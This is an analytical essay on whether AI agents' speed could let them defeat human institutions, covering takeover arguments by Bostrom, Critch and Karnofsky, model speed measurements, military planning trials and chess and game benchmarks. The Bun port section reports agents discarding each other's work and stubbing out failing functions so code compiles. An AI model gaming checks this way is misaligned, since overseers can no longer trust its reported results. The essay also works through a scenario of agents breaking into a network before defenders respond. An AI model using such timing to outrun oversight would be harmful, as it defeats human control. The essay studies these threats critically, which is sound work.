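# Speed of AI agents as an advantage in strategic conflict with humans

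## The argument that faster AI agents would defeat human institutions

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. It might open a web page, write code, run it and check the result. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually chooses each step. Companies already use agents to write software, and people use them to attack or defend computer networks. Agents do many of these tasks faster than people, so some writers have asked whether speed alone could decide a conflict between AI agents and the companies, markets, armies and governments that would have to stop them.

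Such a conflict could begin because a state or a criminal group pointed agents at a target, or because agents pursued a goal that their developers never intended. The argument from speed runs the same way in either case:

1. AI agents think and act many times faster than people.
2. Contests reward whoever acts first.
3. Human institutions react slowly.
4. So AI agents would win contests against human institutions, even if the agents were no cleverer than the people they faced.

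According to the argument from speed, an AI agent with the abilities of a competent office worker could defeat human institutions if it ran fast enough. The more familiar fear about AI is that a system far more intelligent than any person would invent weapons or make plans that nobody could foresee.

The argument's premises imply that AI agents would act faster than human institutions, but not that they would be fast enough to win. Acting first matters a great deal in some contests and very little in others, and a slow institution may still respond in time.

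### Fast minds and slow-motion videos

The usual name for a fast mind, "speed superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence* (2022) defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom writes that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

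These claims are about serial speed, the rate at which one agent completes steps that must be done in order, like the lines of a proof.

Bostrom then asks how the outside world would look to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. If a friend dropped a teacup, the fast mind could watch it fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A one-metre fall lasts about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter at that speed, but the difference hardly affects the argument.) Meanwhile, the friend's alarm would still be travelling along his nerves to his muscles. This delay between a signal and the response to it is called latency, and the friend's is so long that the cup would break before he moved.

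The cup in Bostrom's passage still falls at its normal speed. A fast mind has what feels like an hour to think about the fall, but it can't catch the cup unless it controls a hand or robot arm that can get there in half a second. Premise 1 treats thinking faster and acting faster as the same thing, but the passage supports only the claim that such minds would think faster. The claim that they would act faster needs separate support.

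In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch recalls about twelve years of trying to persuade people that AI could endanger humanity. They would ask for a story of how things go wrong, think of a way to prevent that particular story, and stop worrying. So he began to show them a slow-motion video of people on a railway platform who hardly seem to move. He then asks the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world that decide and act 10 million times faster than people for a calendar year, which to them would be 10 million years. Humans would be to such systems roughly what plants are to humans.

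The figure of 10 million is a ratio of component speeds, so it is a poor measure of how much faster a whole mind would run. A commenter under Critch's post reconstructs it as one gigahertz, a rate at which a processor can switch, divided by 100 hertz, roughly how often a neuron can fire. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the same ratio for components. But a computer may need far more sequential steps to produce a thought than a brain does, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once. If it needed 100,000 times as many, components 10 million times faster would yield a mind 100 times faster. Several of Critch's commenters rejected the figure of 10 million. One of them proposed 100 instead and thought that the argument mostly worked at that speed too. The speed of current agents has to be measured, because it can't be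 inferred from clock rates alone.

The video shows a much smaller speed difference than the claim it illustrates. Another commenter estimated that the film-maker shot it at 1,300 frames per second and played it back at 50, which makes the action 26 times slower than in real life.

Critch says he tried the argument on around 30 people, about half of whom saw the video, and that those who saw it spent considerably longer thinking up their own ways for things to go wrong. This is informal evidence that the video persuades people, not that fast agents would win. One critic in the thread made this complaint and asked for at least one concrete attack that a speed advantage would make possible for an AI but not for people. Critch partly agrees, writing that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient, though it is "a big deal in a lot of scenarios".

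### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also concludes that AI systems no cleverer than people could win. He attributes their advantage to parallel scale, the number of agents or attempts that run at the same time, and does not assume that any of the systems is fast.

Karnofsky's estimate relies on the fact that developing an AI system takes much more computation than running it. He supposes that someone develops an AI around 2036 that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. He assumes that training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the computing power that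 trained the system to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run further copies.

Karnofsky says these inputs are rough, and his scenario also assumes that the copies coordinate with one another against humans. But it doesn't require any copy to think faster than a person. It doesn't require greater intelligence either, as reflected in the title of his interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over even if they're no smarter than humans*.

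Running one agent faster has different effects from running more agents in parallel. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A large group also has to divide up the work and spend time communicating. For these reasons, *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind can do more or less anything that a comparable group can. A group can't always match a fast mind, however. An agent that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person could keep up 1,000 telephone conversations by switching between them, but 1,000 agents at human speed can't finish one chain of reasoning 1,000 times sooner.

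Even if every step of Karnofsky's argument is right, it lends little support to the argument from speed. The AIs he describes win because they end up with more workers and resources, and they could take years to prepare.

### Four days a year

In the comments on Critch's post, one participant accepted that an AI might make decisions 100 times faster than people, but thought this would be useless without full information about the humans' plans, since they could meet offline with no electronics in the room. Another commenter compared this to a war, or a competition between two firms, in which one side gets only four days per year but has a very well-secured room to discuss its decisions in. The commenter said the room didn't seem to help much.

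Four days in 365 is about 1 in 91, so the analogy roughly matches the hundredfold advantage under discussion. It is hard to see how the slow side could survive. If its four days were evenly spaced, the enemy would have three months between them to move armies, build factories and sign treaties.

The analogy makes secrecy look like poor compensation for slowness, and I think most readers would agree. It also assumes something the objector had disputed, that during the other 361 days everything on the fast side runs at full speed, including its lorries and assembly lines, while everything on the slow side stands still, including its sentries and burglar alarms. An AI that thought 91 times faster but had to move its goods in ordinary lorries would have a much smaller advantage. Human institutions also do not freeze between decisions, since guards stay on duty and standing orders remain in force.

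### When speed decides a contest

To get from a lead to a victory, the argument has to compare two lengths of time. On the attacker's side is the time it takes to reach the point of no return, the moment after which the defender can no longer undo the loss at an acceptable cost. On the defender's side is the response time, which has three parts: the time to detect the attack, the time to decide what to do, and the time to carry it out. Speed is decisive when

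time to the point of no return < time to detect + time to decide + time to act

and when a slower attacker would have failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that some agents break into a company's network and need 2 hours to copy its most valuable data and destroy the backups. The company's monitoring software raises an alarm after 10 minutes. Its managers take 6 hours to agree to disconnect the network, because they have to find the right people and weigh the cost of shutting down the business. The engineers then need 1 hour to disconnect everything, so they finish more than 5 hours after the agents do. If the company had adopted a rule in advance that the engineers should disconnect on any alarm of this kind without asking, they would have finished 70 minutes after the break-in, before the agents were done.

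| | Managers decide | Preset rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to decide | 6 hours | none |
| Time to act | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Response time | 7 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Attack reaches the point of no return | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Result | Attackers win by 5 hours 10 minutes | Defenders win by 50 minutes |

The agents are equally fast in both columns, but in one the company has made its decisions beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives an example of this from the American retail chain Target. Companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them, but if someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can step in at once. The company may have spent months or years working out the procedures that put the employee there.

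A human team that needed 20 hours for the same break-in would lose even to the slow managers, so in that comparison the agents' speed would decide the outcome. A team that needed 5 hours would win, so the agents' extra speed would give them no advantage over that team. Once an attacker is fast enough to win, more speed does not help, so the agents would gain nothing in this contest by finishing in 2 seconds instead of 2 hours.

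To beat the preset rule, the agents would have to finish in under 70 minutes instead of 120, which means working about 1.7 times faster. But if they spend 90 of those 120 minutes waiting for large files to copy, even infinitely fast thinking would only cut the total to 90 minutes, and they would still lose. Computer engineers know the general form of this limit as Amdahl's law. The agents might do better to hide, because if the alarm came after 3 hours instead of 10 minutes, they would win without speeding up, whether or not the company had its rule.

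The rule covers only the kinds of attack that someone foresaw, and it shuts down the business on every false alarm.

Many contests last longer than one attack and one response. Each side repeatedly observes the situation, orients itself (makes sense of what it observed), decides and acts, a sequence known as the decision cycle or OODA loop. The American fighter pilot John Boyd built a theory of conflict on the advantage of completing this cycle faster than the enemy. The same comparison applies to each round, but a defender who loses one round may still be able to fight the next.

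### Three doubts

Physical delays are the most common objection in the discussion of Critch's post. One commenter gives the example of a military drone that must wait for a human operator's permission to fire. Giving an AI full control would remove that wait, but the drone would still need time to aim, fly to a new position, refuel, rearm, and be repaired.

A second doubt is that the defender may have deep reserves. A country can lose a province, or a bank a day's trading, and still have plenty left to fight with, so the point of no return is much further off than the first loss suggests. Karnofsky himself considers civilisation "pretty robust" because it came through two world wars without seeming to come close to collapse.

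The remaining reason for doubt is that the defenders will have AI too. In premise 3, people do the detecting and deciding, but an institution could hand part of that work to machines as fast as the attacker's. The topics of *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Hear This Idea's interview with the AI researcher Katja Grace, include whether autonomous AI systems would be radically more powerful than humans with AI tools.

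## How fast current AI agents think and act

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers measure a model's speed in output tokens per second. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. The most capable models, known as frontier models, usually produce between a few dozen and a little over 100 tokens per second on ordinary data-centre chips.

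Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a setting that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output rate. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the setting does not change the model's abilities or shorten the wait before the first token. Cerebras and Groq, which design chips specifically for running such models, have advertised rates from several hundred to a few thousand tokens per second, mostly for models smaller than the frontier ones.

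The table sets round figures for these speeds beside equally round figures for people.

| | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Adult typing | 40 | 0.9 |
| Adult speaking | 150 | 3.3 |
| Adult reading silently | 240 | 5.3 |
| Frontier model at a typical rate | 2,700 | 60 |
| The same model sped up 2.5 times | 6,750 | 150 |
| Smaller model on specialised chips | 45,000 | 1,000 |

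A frontier model generating 60 tokens per second writes about 18 times faster than a person talks and nearly 70 times faster than a person types. These speedups are far below the 10,000 times in Bostrom's example and the 10 million times in Critch's, but closer to the 100 times that one of Critch's commenters proposed instead.

Even these ratios are only a loose guide to how fast a model thinks, because current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, while a person can see that a plan won't work without putting the reasoning into words.

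### Why a model writes one token at a time

To choose the next token, a model passes the text so far through dozens of layers of arithmetic, each working on the output of the one before. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the layers again. The model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token is part of the input for the next. The tokens of an existing document are all available at the start, so the model can process them in parallel and take in a long report in seconds.

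Arithmetic accounts for surprisingly little of the time per token. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and the chips have to fetch them from memory again for each new token. Roughly,

time per token ≈ (bytes of weights fetched ÷ memory bandwidth) + time to pass results between chips

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that all the chips together can fetch per second.

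A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, on a chip that can fetch 4 trillion bytes per second, would take 25 milliseconds for one pass through the weights, which allows 40 tokens per second. Eight such chips could share the fetching and finish it in about 3 milliseconds, but they would have to exchange partial results at every layer. If those exchanges add 2 milliseconds, the model produces about 195 tokens per second. With 64 chips, the fetching takes only about 0.4 milliseconds but the exchanges still take 2, so eight times as many chips only roughly doubles the speed, to about 420 tokens per second. In practice, the exchanges would probably take longer with so many chips.

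Engineers can get around this by training a smaller model, storing each weight in fewer bytes, or building a model that uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token. Cerebras and Groq keep the weights in memory on the chip, which makes fetching them much faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so part of the work happens in parallel.

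A provider can also fetch the weights once and use them for many customers' conversations at the same time. Running 100 copies of a model therefore costs far less than 100 times as much as running one, but making one copy run 100 times faster may be impossible at any price. The hardware is better suited to running many workers, the advantage Karnofsky described, than to running the much faster ones that the argument from speed needs.

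### From tokens to finished tasks

An agent spends much of its time waiting for things other than its own output, such as test runs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent has to fix a bug in a program. It writes 6,000 tokens at 60 tokens per second, which takes 100 seconds. Its first four fixes fail, so it runs the program's tests five times, at two minutes a run. The whole job takes 700 seconds. A model 2.5 times as fast would cut that to 640 seconds, and an infinitely fast model would still need ten minutes. An agent that got the fix right the first time would finish in under four minutes at the original speed.

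Real projects run into the same delays. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used agents to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner has an interest in the story because he wrote the original Bun, now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an Anthropic model that was not yet on sale. However, the new version does work, and Anthropic is evidently shipping it to customers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

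The old code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. The port took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner used about 50 workflows, each a script that assigns tasks to a group of agents. He ran at most four workflows at once, with 16 agents in each, so about 64 agents were working at the peak.

Sumner first discussed with the model for three hours how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files. After that, the agents went through all 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that writing the code took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Sumner counts some 16,000 of those errors. The agents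 needed most of the remaining eight days to get the program to start, to pass its tests on six kinds of computer, and to clean up the code.

Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. On that guess, the agents finished about 33 times faster. But there were about 21 times as many agents as engineers, so each agent did only about 1.6 times as much per calendar day as an engineer would have. The agents also worked through the night. Three engineers work perhaps 5,400 hours in a year, while 64 agents running for 11 days worked nearly 17,000, so each agent would have done about a third as much per hour as an engineer.

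That calculation understates the speed of each agent, because 64 was the peak. Sumner's log shows many hours in which the agents saved only one or two changes. The token count supports a higher estimate. The project used 690 million output tokens, which a single agent writing continuously at 60 tokens per second would need 133 days to produce. By this estimate, one agent does the work of about eight engineers, and running many agents at once makes the job another twelve times faster, cutting it from 133 days to 11. On either estimate, running agents in parallel contributed more than the speed of each agent.

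Waiting and idle time account for most of the difference between the two estimates. If all 64 agents ran throughout, each averaged about 11 tokens per second. Two minutes into the main run, some agents issued commands that hid or discarded the others' unfinished work, and Sumner had to ban those commands along with any slow ones. A single slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and some tests took more than a minute each. At one point, the agents got code to compile by replacing functions that caused problems with empty ones. Stopping this took a change to the reviewers' instructions and a few hours. The finished port introduced 19 known new bugs, which the team has since fixed.

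Translating code also suits agents unusually well. Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten packages of code to new languages in a single month. The agents on the Bun project could work on hundreds of files independently and had a working original to copy. They could also check their work against a test suite with around a million checks, and no such suite exists for how an opponent will respond to a plan.

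### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force timed AI tools against military staff in three 2025 trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). DASH-1, in April, tested how they decide which actions are possible and permissible against a target, according to the military communications association AFCEA. The Air Force claimed that AI made this step seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

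The task in DASH-2, that summer, was to choose the best weapon and aircraft for a given target. Six companies and one military team watched battle staff and had two weeks to build tools for them. The organisers then compared crews with and without the tools. DASH-3, in September, covered fuller plans, such as how to protect a disabled ship or relocate aircraft from a damaged base, and included Canadian and British staff. MASH, a follow-up in 2026, combined tools for all three steps.

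| Trial | Staff without AI | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | about 19 minutes; 48% of plans workable | under 1 minute; 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time |

The DASH-2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses them to calculate a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. A commander who needs one good plan would care more about how soon the plans arrive, and by that measure the tools were 120 times faster.

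The general also said that some of the AI's plans were not completely viable. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the staff, and that one small adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts could be true, since people's plans also have faults. In DASH-3, fewer than half of the human plans were workable.

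Finding bad plans takes time if a person has to do it. Two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. Nobody would check them all, but then either the software or a person working at human speed has to choose which ones to check. The general expected people to keep checking the plans "for the foreseeable future".

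The DASH-3 result looks better for the AI because the best tool was both faster and more reliable. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the figures in the table and quotes the experiment's director as saying that the tools were up to 90 per cent faster. A 90 per cent cut from 19 minutes would leave about two minutes, so the speed advantage was perhaps ten to twenty times.

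The same director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and chose problems outside their normal training. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure. The company behind the best tool had tidied and converted all of that material so its software could use it. Ohlund did not think any of the six companies' tools were ready for real operations.

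The tools also did only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts between a problem and a plan it can carry out. If every step took the same time, making one 20 times faster would shorten the process by about 7 per cent. The Air Force intends to automate the other steps, and MASH was a move in that direction. An officer who took part told Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, that his team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. This is one man's recollection, and the tasks differed from those in the earlier trials. But his estimate includes the time people spent working, and the gain is much smaller than when only the software was timed.

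### Whether better models will be slow

Later agents could be faster or slower than those measured in 2026. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that developers must trade a model's speed against the quality of its thinking, and will often choose quality. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced fewer tokens per second than GPT-3.5, but people still preferred it for many tasks. For work like running a company, he expects customers to accept delays in exchange for better decisions. His guess, which he calls speculative, is that models for the hardest tasks will end up within 10 to 100 times human speed.

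Critics of this view argue that many uses reward a quick answer over a slightly better one and that extra reasoning has diminishing returns, so AI systems will reach good decisions much sooner than people do. One critic expects a ratio closer to 1,000. Developers can also reduce the time per token without lowering quality. A smaller model with the same abilities has fewer bytes to fetch, and a chip with more bandwidth fetches them faster.

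Anthropic's fast setting runs the same model at a higher speed, so its price history offers some evidence of what speed costs at a fixed quality. When Anthropic introduced the setting in February, it cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). By the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the same gain in speed cost only twice the normal price, according to the third-party guide *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. The price of speed therefore fell within months, though the gain in speed didn't grow. A better test would give successive models the same tasks and record how many seconds each takes to reach the same score.

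Customers' choices give Barnett some support. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic recommended the fast setting for live debugging and other urgent work, and the standard one for long runs in which an agent works alone. Sumner also gave up some speed for quality by having his agents save each line of the port only after two reviews and a round of corrections.

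People made these choices in peacetime, and most of them had no opponent. An attacker has a reason to accept worse thinking in order to finish in 50 minutes if they expect the defenders to respond in an hour, but not if they expect to go unnoticed for a month.

Barnett's trade-off also matters less to the argument from speed than it may seem, because that argument concerns agents about as capable as an ordinary office worker. For a fixed level of ability, the reply to Barnett looks right: better hardware and smaller models should keep making such agents faster, even if developers use their best hardware for slower, more capable models. But the defenders could then consult those slower models. Whether a fast agent of ordinary ability beats a slower, more capable one depends on the contest, and chess players have tested this by giving one side less time on the clock.

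## Chess and StarCraft as tests of what extra speed is worth

A chess organiser can give one player an hour and the other ten minutes, and leave everything else about the game unchanged. Wars and takeover battles don't allow such a clean comparison. Testers of chess engines, programs that choose moves by searching through possible continuations, can also match an engine against an exact copy of itself. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a typical set-up, in which one copy of the engine Stockfish has 90 seconds for 40 moves and the other has 45 seconds for the same number.

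### What a doubling is worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score, per game,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 200 gives 76 per cent.

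If each doubling of thinking time added 60 Elo points, a player 100 times faster than an otherwise equal opponent would gain about 400 points, because a 100-fold speedup is about 6.6 doublings. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 91 per cent.

The measured gains from extra time are smaller. *Time odds matches*, on rebel13.nl, gives results for two strong engines, each playing against copies of itself with more or less time.

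| Thinking time | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | +37 | +55 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | +35 | +47 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | +15 | +44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | +27 | +34 |
| Total for 16 times as long | +114 | +180 |

Komodo gains less from each doubling than from the one before. Stockfish's gains are more erratic, perhaps by chance, but its last two doublings added much less than its first two. If every further doubling added as much as the last one in the table, 100 times as much thinking time would add about 185 points to Stockfish's rating and 270 to Komodo's. The expected scores would then be 74 and 83 per cent instead of 91, and lower if the gains kept shrinking. Even these figures may be too high, because games between copies of one engine tend to exaggerate the value of extra time, which is why rebel13.nl calls its own ratings "imaginary".

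The gain shrinks partly because strong engines draw most of their games. Once the slower player stops making losing mistakes, the faster one can't win. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a computer-chess forum, Blass recalls that a doubling used to add about 70 Elo points and says it adds almost nothing for today's top engines. In *Doubling of time control*, on the same forum, Laskos extrapolated to a level at which Komodo would draw every game against itself and extra time would add nothing, though he later withdrew some of his more general claims.

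Human institutions make many losing mistakes, so this ceiling may not protect them from faster opponents. Chess engines with very little time to search resemble these institutions more closely, and chess programmers report that such engines gain up to 300 rating points when their search time doubles.

The same figures show how much extra speed is needed to make up for a lack of skill. At Komodo's average of 45 points per doubling, a player needs about 22 times as much thinking time to match an opponent rated 200 points higher, and about 470 times as much to match one rated 400 points higher. At Stockfish's average, the multiples for the same gaps are about 130 and 17,000.

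### Grandmasters in a hurry

Human players also lose little strength when they have to hurry. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) studied exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played about half a dozen strong opponents at once, with his clock running on every board. He had perhaps a sixth of his opponents' time per game and performed roughly 100 points below his tournament rating. That is about 40 points per halving of his time, close to the engines' figures. He would still have been the favourite against someone normally 200 points weaker, with an expected score of 64 per cent instead of 76.

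Kasparov is one exceptional player, but Bruce Burns (2004) found a similar pattern among many other players. Their results in blitz games, which allow less than 5 per cent of the normal time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The usual explanation is that experts recognise good moves from patterns learned over years of study. The stronger player has done much of the thinking before the game begins, as the retail chain Target had before its employee met the thief.

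Hurrying still causes blunders. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares two programs that imitate human players, only one of which receives the clock time as an input. In positions where the humans had almost run out of time, the program without the clock played better than they did by about 0.15 pawns per move, while the one with it came within 0.014 pawns of human play. When the researchers changed its clock input to show plenty of time in the same positions, it blundered less often, which suggests that time pressure caused many of the mistakes.

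### AlphaStar's extra clicks

A faster chess player can think more about each move but never gets an extra move. The computer game StarCraft II has no turns, so a faster player can also act more often. Players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that is mostly hidden from them, and professionals issue several hundred commands a minute.

In January 2019, the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind argued that AlphaStar did not win because of its speed. The program averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with MaNa's 390, and took 350 milliseconds on average to respond. DeepMind had also capped AlphaStar's rate at 600 actions per minute over any five seconds and 300 over any full minute.

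Critics replied that the averages did not reflect AlphaStar's speed in the decisive battles, when it briefly exceeded 1,000 actions per minute. Its clicks were also precise, while many of a professional's clicks are redundant. It could fight on several sides at once and pull out each damaged unit just before it died. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera.

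MaNa then beat a version of AlphaStar that had to use the camera. He kept sending a small force into its base, and each time AlphaStar reacted quickly but mistakenly, turning its much larger army back to deal with the threat.

DeepMind published results for a more restricted version of AlphaStar in October 2019. It viewed the map through a movable camera, as human players do, and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, compared with about 50 under the old cap, although the two counts are not strictly comparable. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. It also had to decide in advance when to observe again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could notice unexpected events late. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races on the public server, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players.

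AlphaStar therefore didn't need superhuman clicking to beat nearly everyone. It is harder to say how much clicking contributed to the earlier version's ten wins over professionals, because DeepMind changed the training as well as the caps, and the earlier version had played only one race on one map.

### Language models that answer too late

AlphaStar chose its actions in a fraction of a second, but a language model that reasons before acting may need many seconds. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measures how much that delay hurts performance, using 100 small video games built for the purpose. In one, the player has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers could slow each game or freeze it while the model was thinking.

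| Speed of the game | Games passed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

One of the two researchers, also seeing the games for the first time, passed 9 of 20 at normal speed. In these games the person was faster than the strongest model tested. The writing speeds in the previous section suggested the opposite because they left out reasoning time.

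A less capable model can outscore a more capable one when the game doesn't pause for it to respond. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a commercial model that scores a list of possible choices in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six kinds of game when the games paused for it. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, and Jev averaged 13.51. Both scores are poor, and the fastest model in the test scored only 7.42.

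Size can be traded for speed more directly within one family of models. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the fighting game Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model that answered in 195 milliseconds beat a 7-billion-parameter model that took 354 milliseconds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was faster than both but did worse. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds brought no benefit.

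The researchers also had the models trade shares in a simulated market that gave faster traders better prices. The largest model did best, making a profit of 26.5 per cent with a response time of 713 milliseconds, while a 7-billion-parameter model lost 7 per cent despite responding in 386 milliseconds. These returns are weak evidence about real profits because they come from one day's prices for two shares, but the ranking makes sense because a trader who misjudges the market gains nothing by trading sooner.

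Whether speed or judgement matters more depends on how often the right answer changes. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, tested this with simulated tasks such as pausing a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. They scored the share of time for which the model's latest decision was correct. For a model that is always right but late,

share of time wrong ≈ response time ÷ average time between changes

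provided that it answers before the next change. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when lateness didn't count, and it took 2.35 seconds. With new information every eight seconds, the correct decision changed about every 22 seconds, so the formula predicts that Astra would be wrong about 11 per cent of the time. In fact its decisions were correct for 87.5 per cent of the time, against 61.6 per cent for Jev, which answers in 0.23 seconds but makes many more mistakes. Averaged over intervals from half a second to eight seconds, Jev led by 58.5 to 49.5. The same arithmetic applies to a committee that takes six hours to decide, which can manage a situation that changes every week but not one that changes every hour.

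Most of these tests have no thinking opponent, but *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a war game against each other. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length, won all its matches when the players took turns, while the quicker Kimi-K2-Instruct won 14 per cent of its matches. When the game ran in real time, the models that reasoned at length often lost to faster ones.

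A specialised program can be faster still. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) reports that a tiny model, taking 29 milliseconds per decision, made 10 kills in the shooting game Doom. A language model with 120 billion parameters took 27 seconds per decision and made none. But only the tiny model had been built for Doom, so speed was not its sole advantage.

### Thinking before the game starts

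A slow model can avoid much of the delay by preparing a faster system in advance. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run programs, it wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate rose from 9 to 31 per cent. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. The instructions raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19 without help from GPT-6.1-sol during play.

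Fast and slow reasoning can also work side by side. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested agents in three simple games, including Snake. When they cut the time per move from 32,000 tokens of thinking to 4,000, the score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1. An agent that answered quickly could cope with the shorter limit, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. A combined agent, in which a quick model could read a slow model's unfinished reasoning, still scored 0.58 under the tightest time limit and 0.50 in the hardest games. In trials against a real clock, the planner scored only 0.04 at Snake even though each move lasted six minutes, which is slow by human standards.

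Training can also reduce how much performance a model loses when it has less time to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on games that paused while it thought, then cut its thinking per move from 400 tokens to 50. It lost at least 97 per cent of its score. A copy trained on games that kept running while it thought lost 18 per cent on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The poor results of current models therefore partly reflect how developers train them, and later agents may be much harder to outpace.

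### What games leave out

Games fix many things that people in a real conflict can change. StarCraft hides the enemy's army, but a player knows that both sides began with equal resources and that no second army is waiting outside the map. An agent attacking a company can't be sure it has found every backup. A chess player who is short of time can't start requiring a signature on paper for every move, as a bank can for large transfers. An ally might join the losing side halfway through a war, but a stronger player can't do that in a chess game.

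The slower player can't stop the game either. Pausing raised Astra's pass rate from 9 to 75 per cent, more than a 64-fold slowdown did. People facing faster agents might gain as much if they could impose a pause, as a company can by disconnecting its network. But attackers also have more freedom outside a game, and agents that had already copied themselves onto other companies' computers would keep running.

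## Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and the theory of decision cycles

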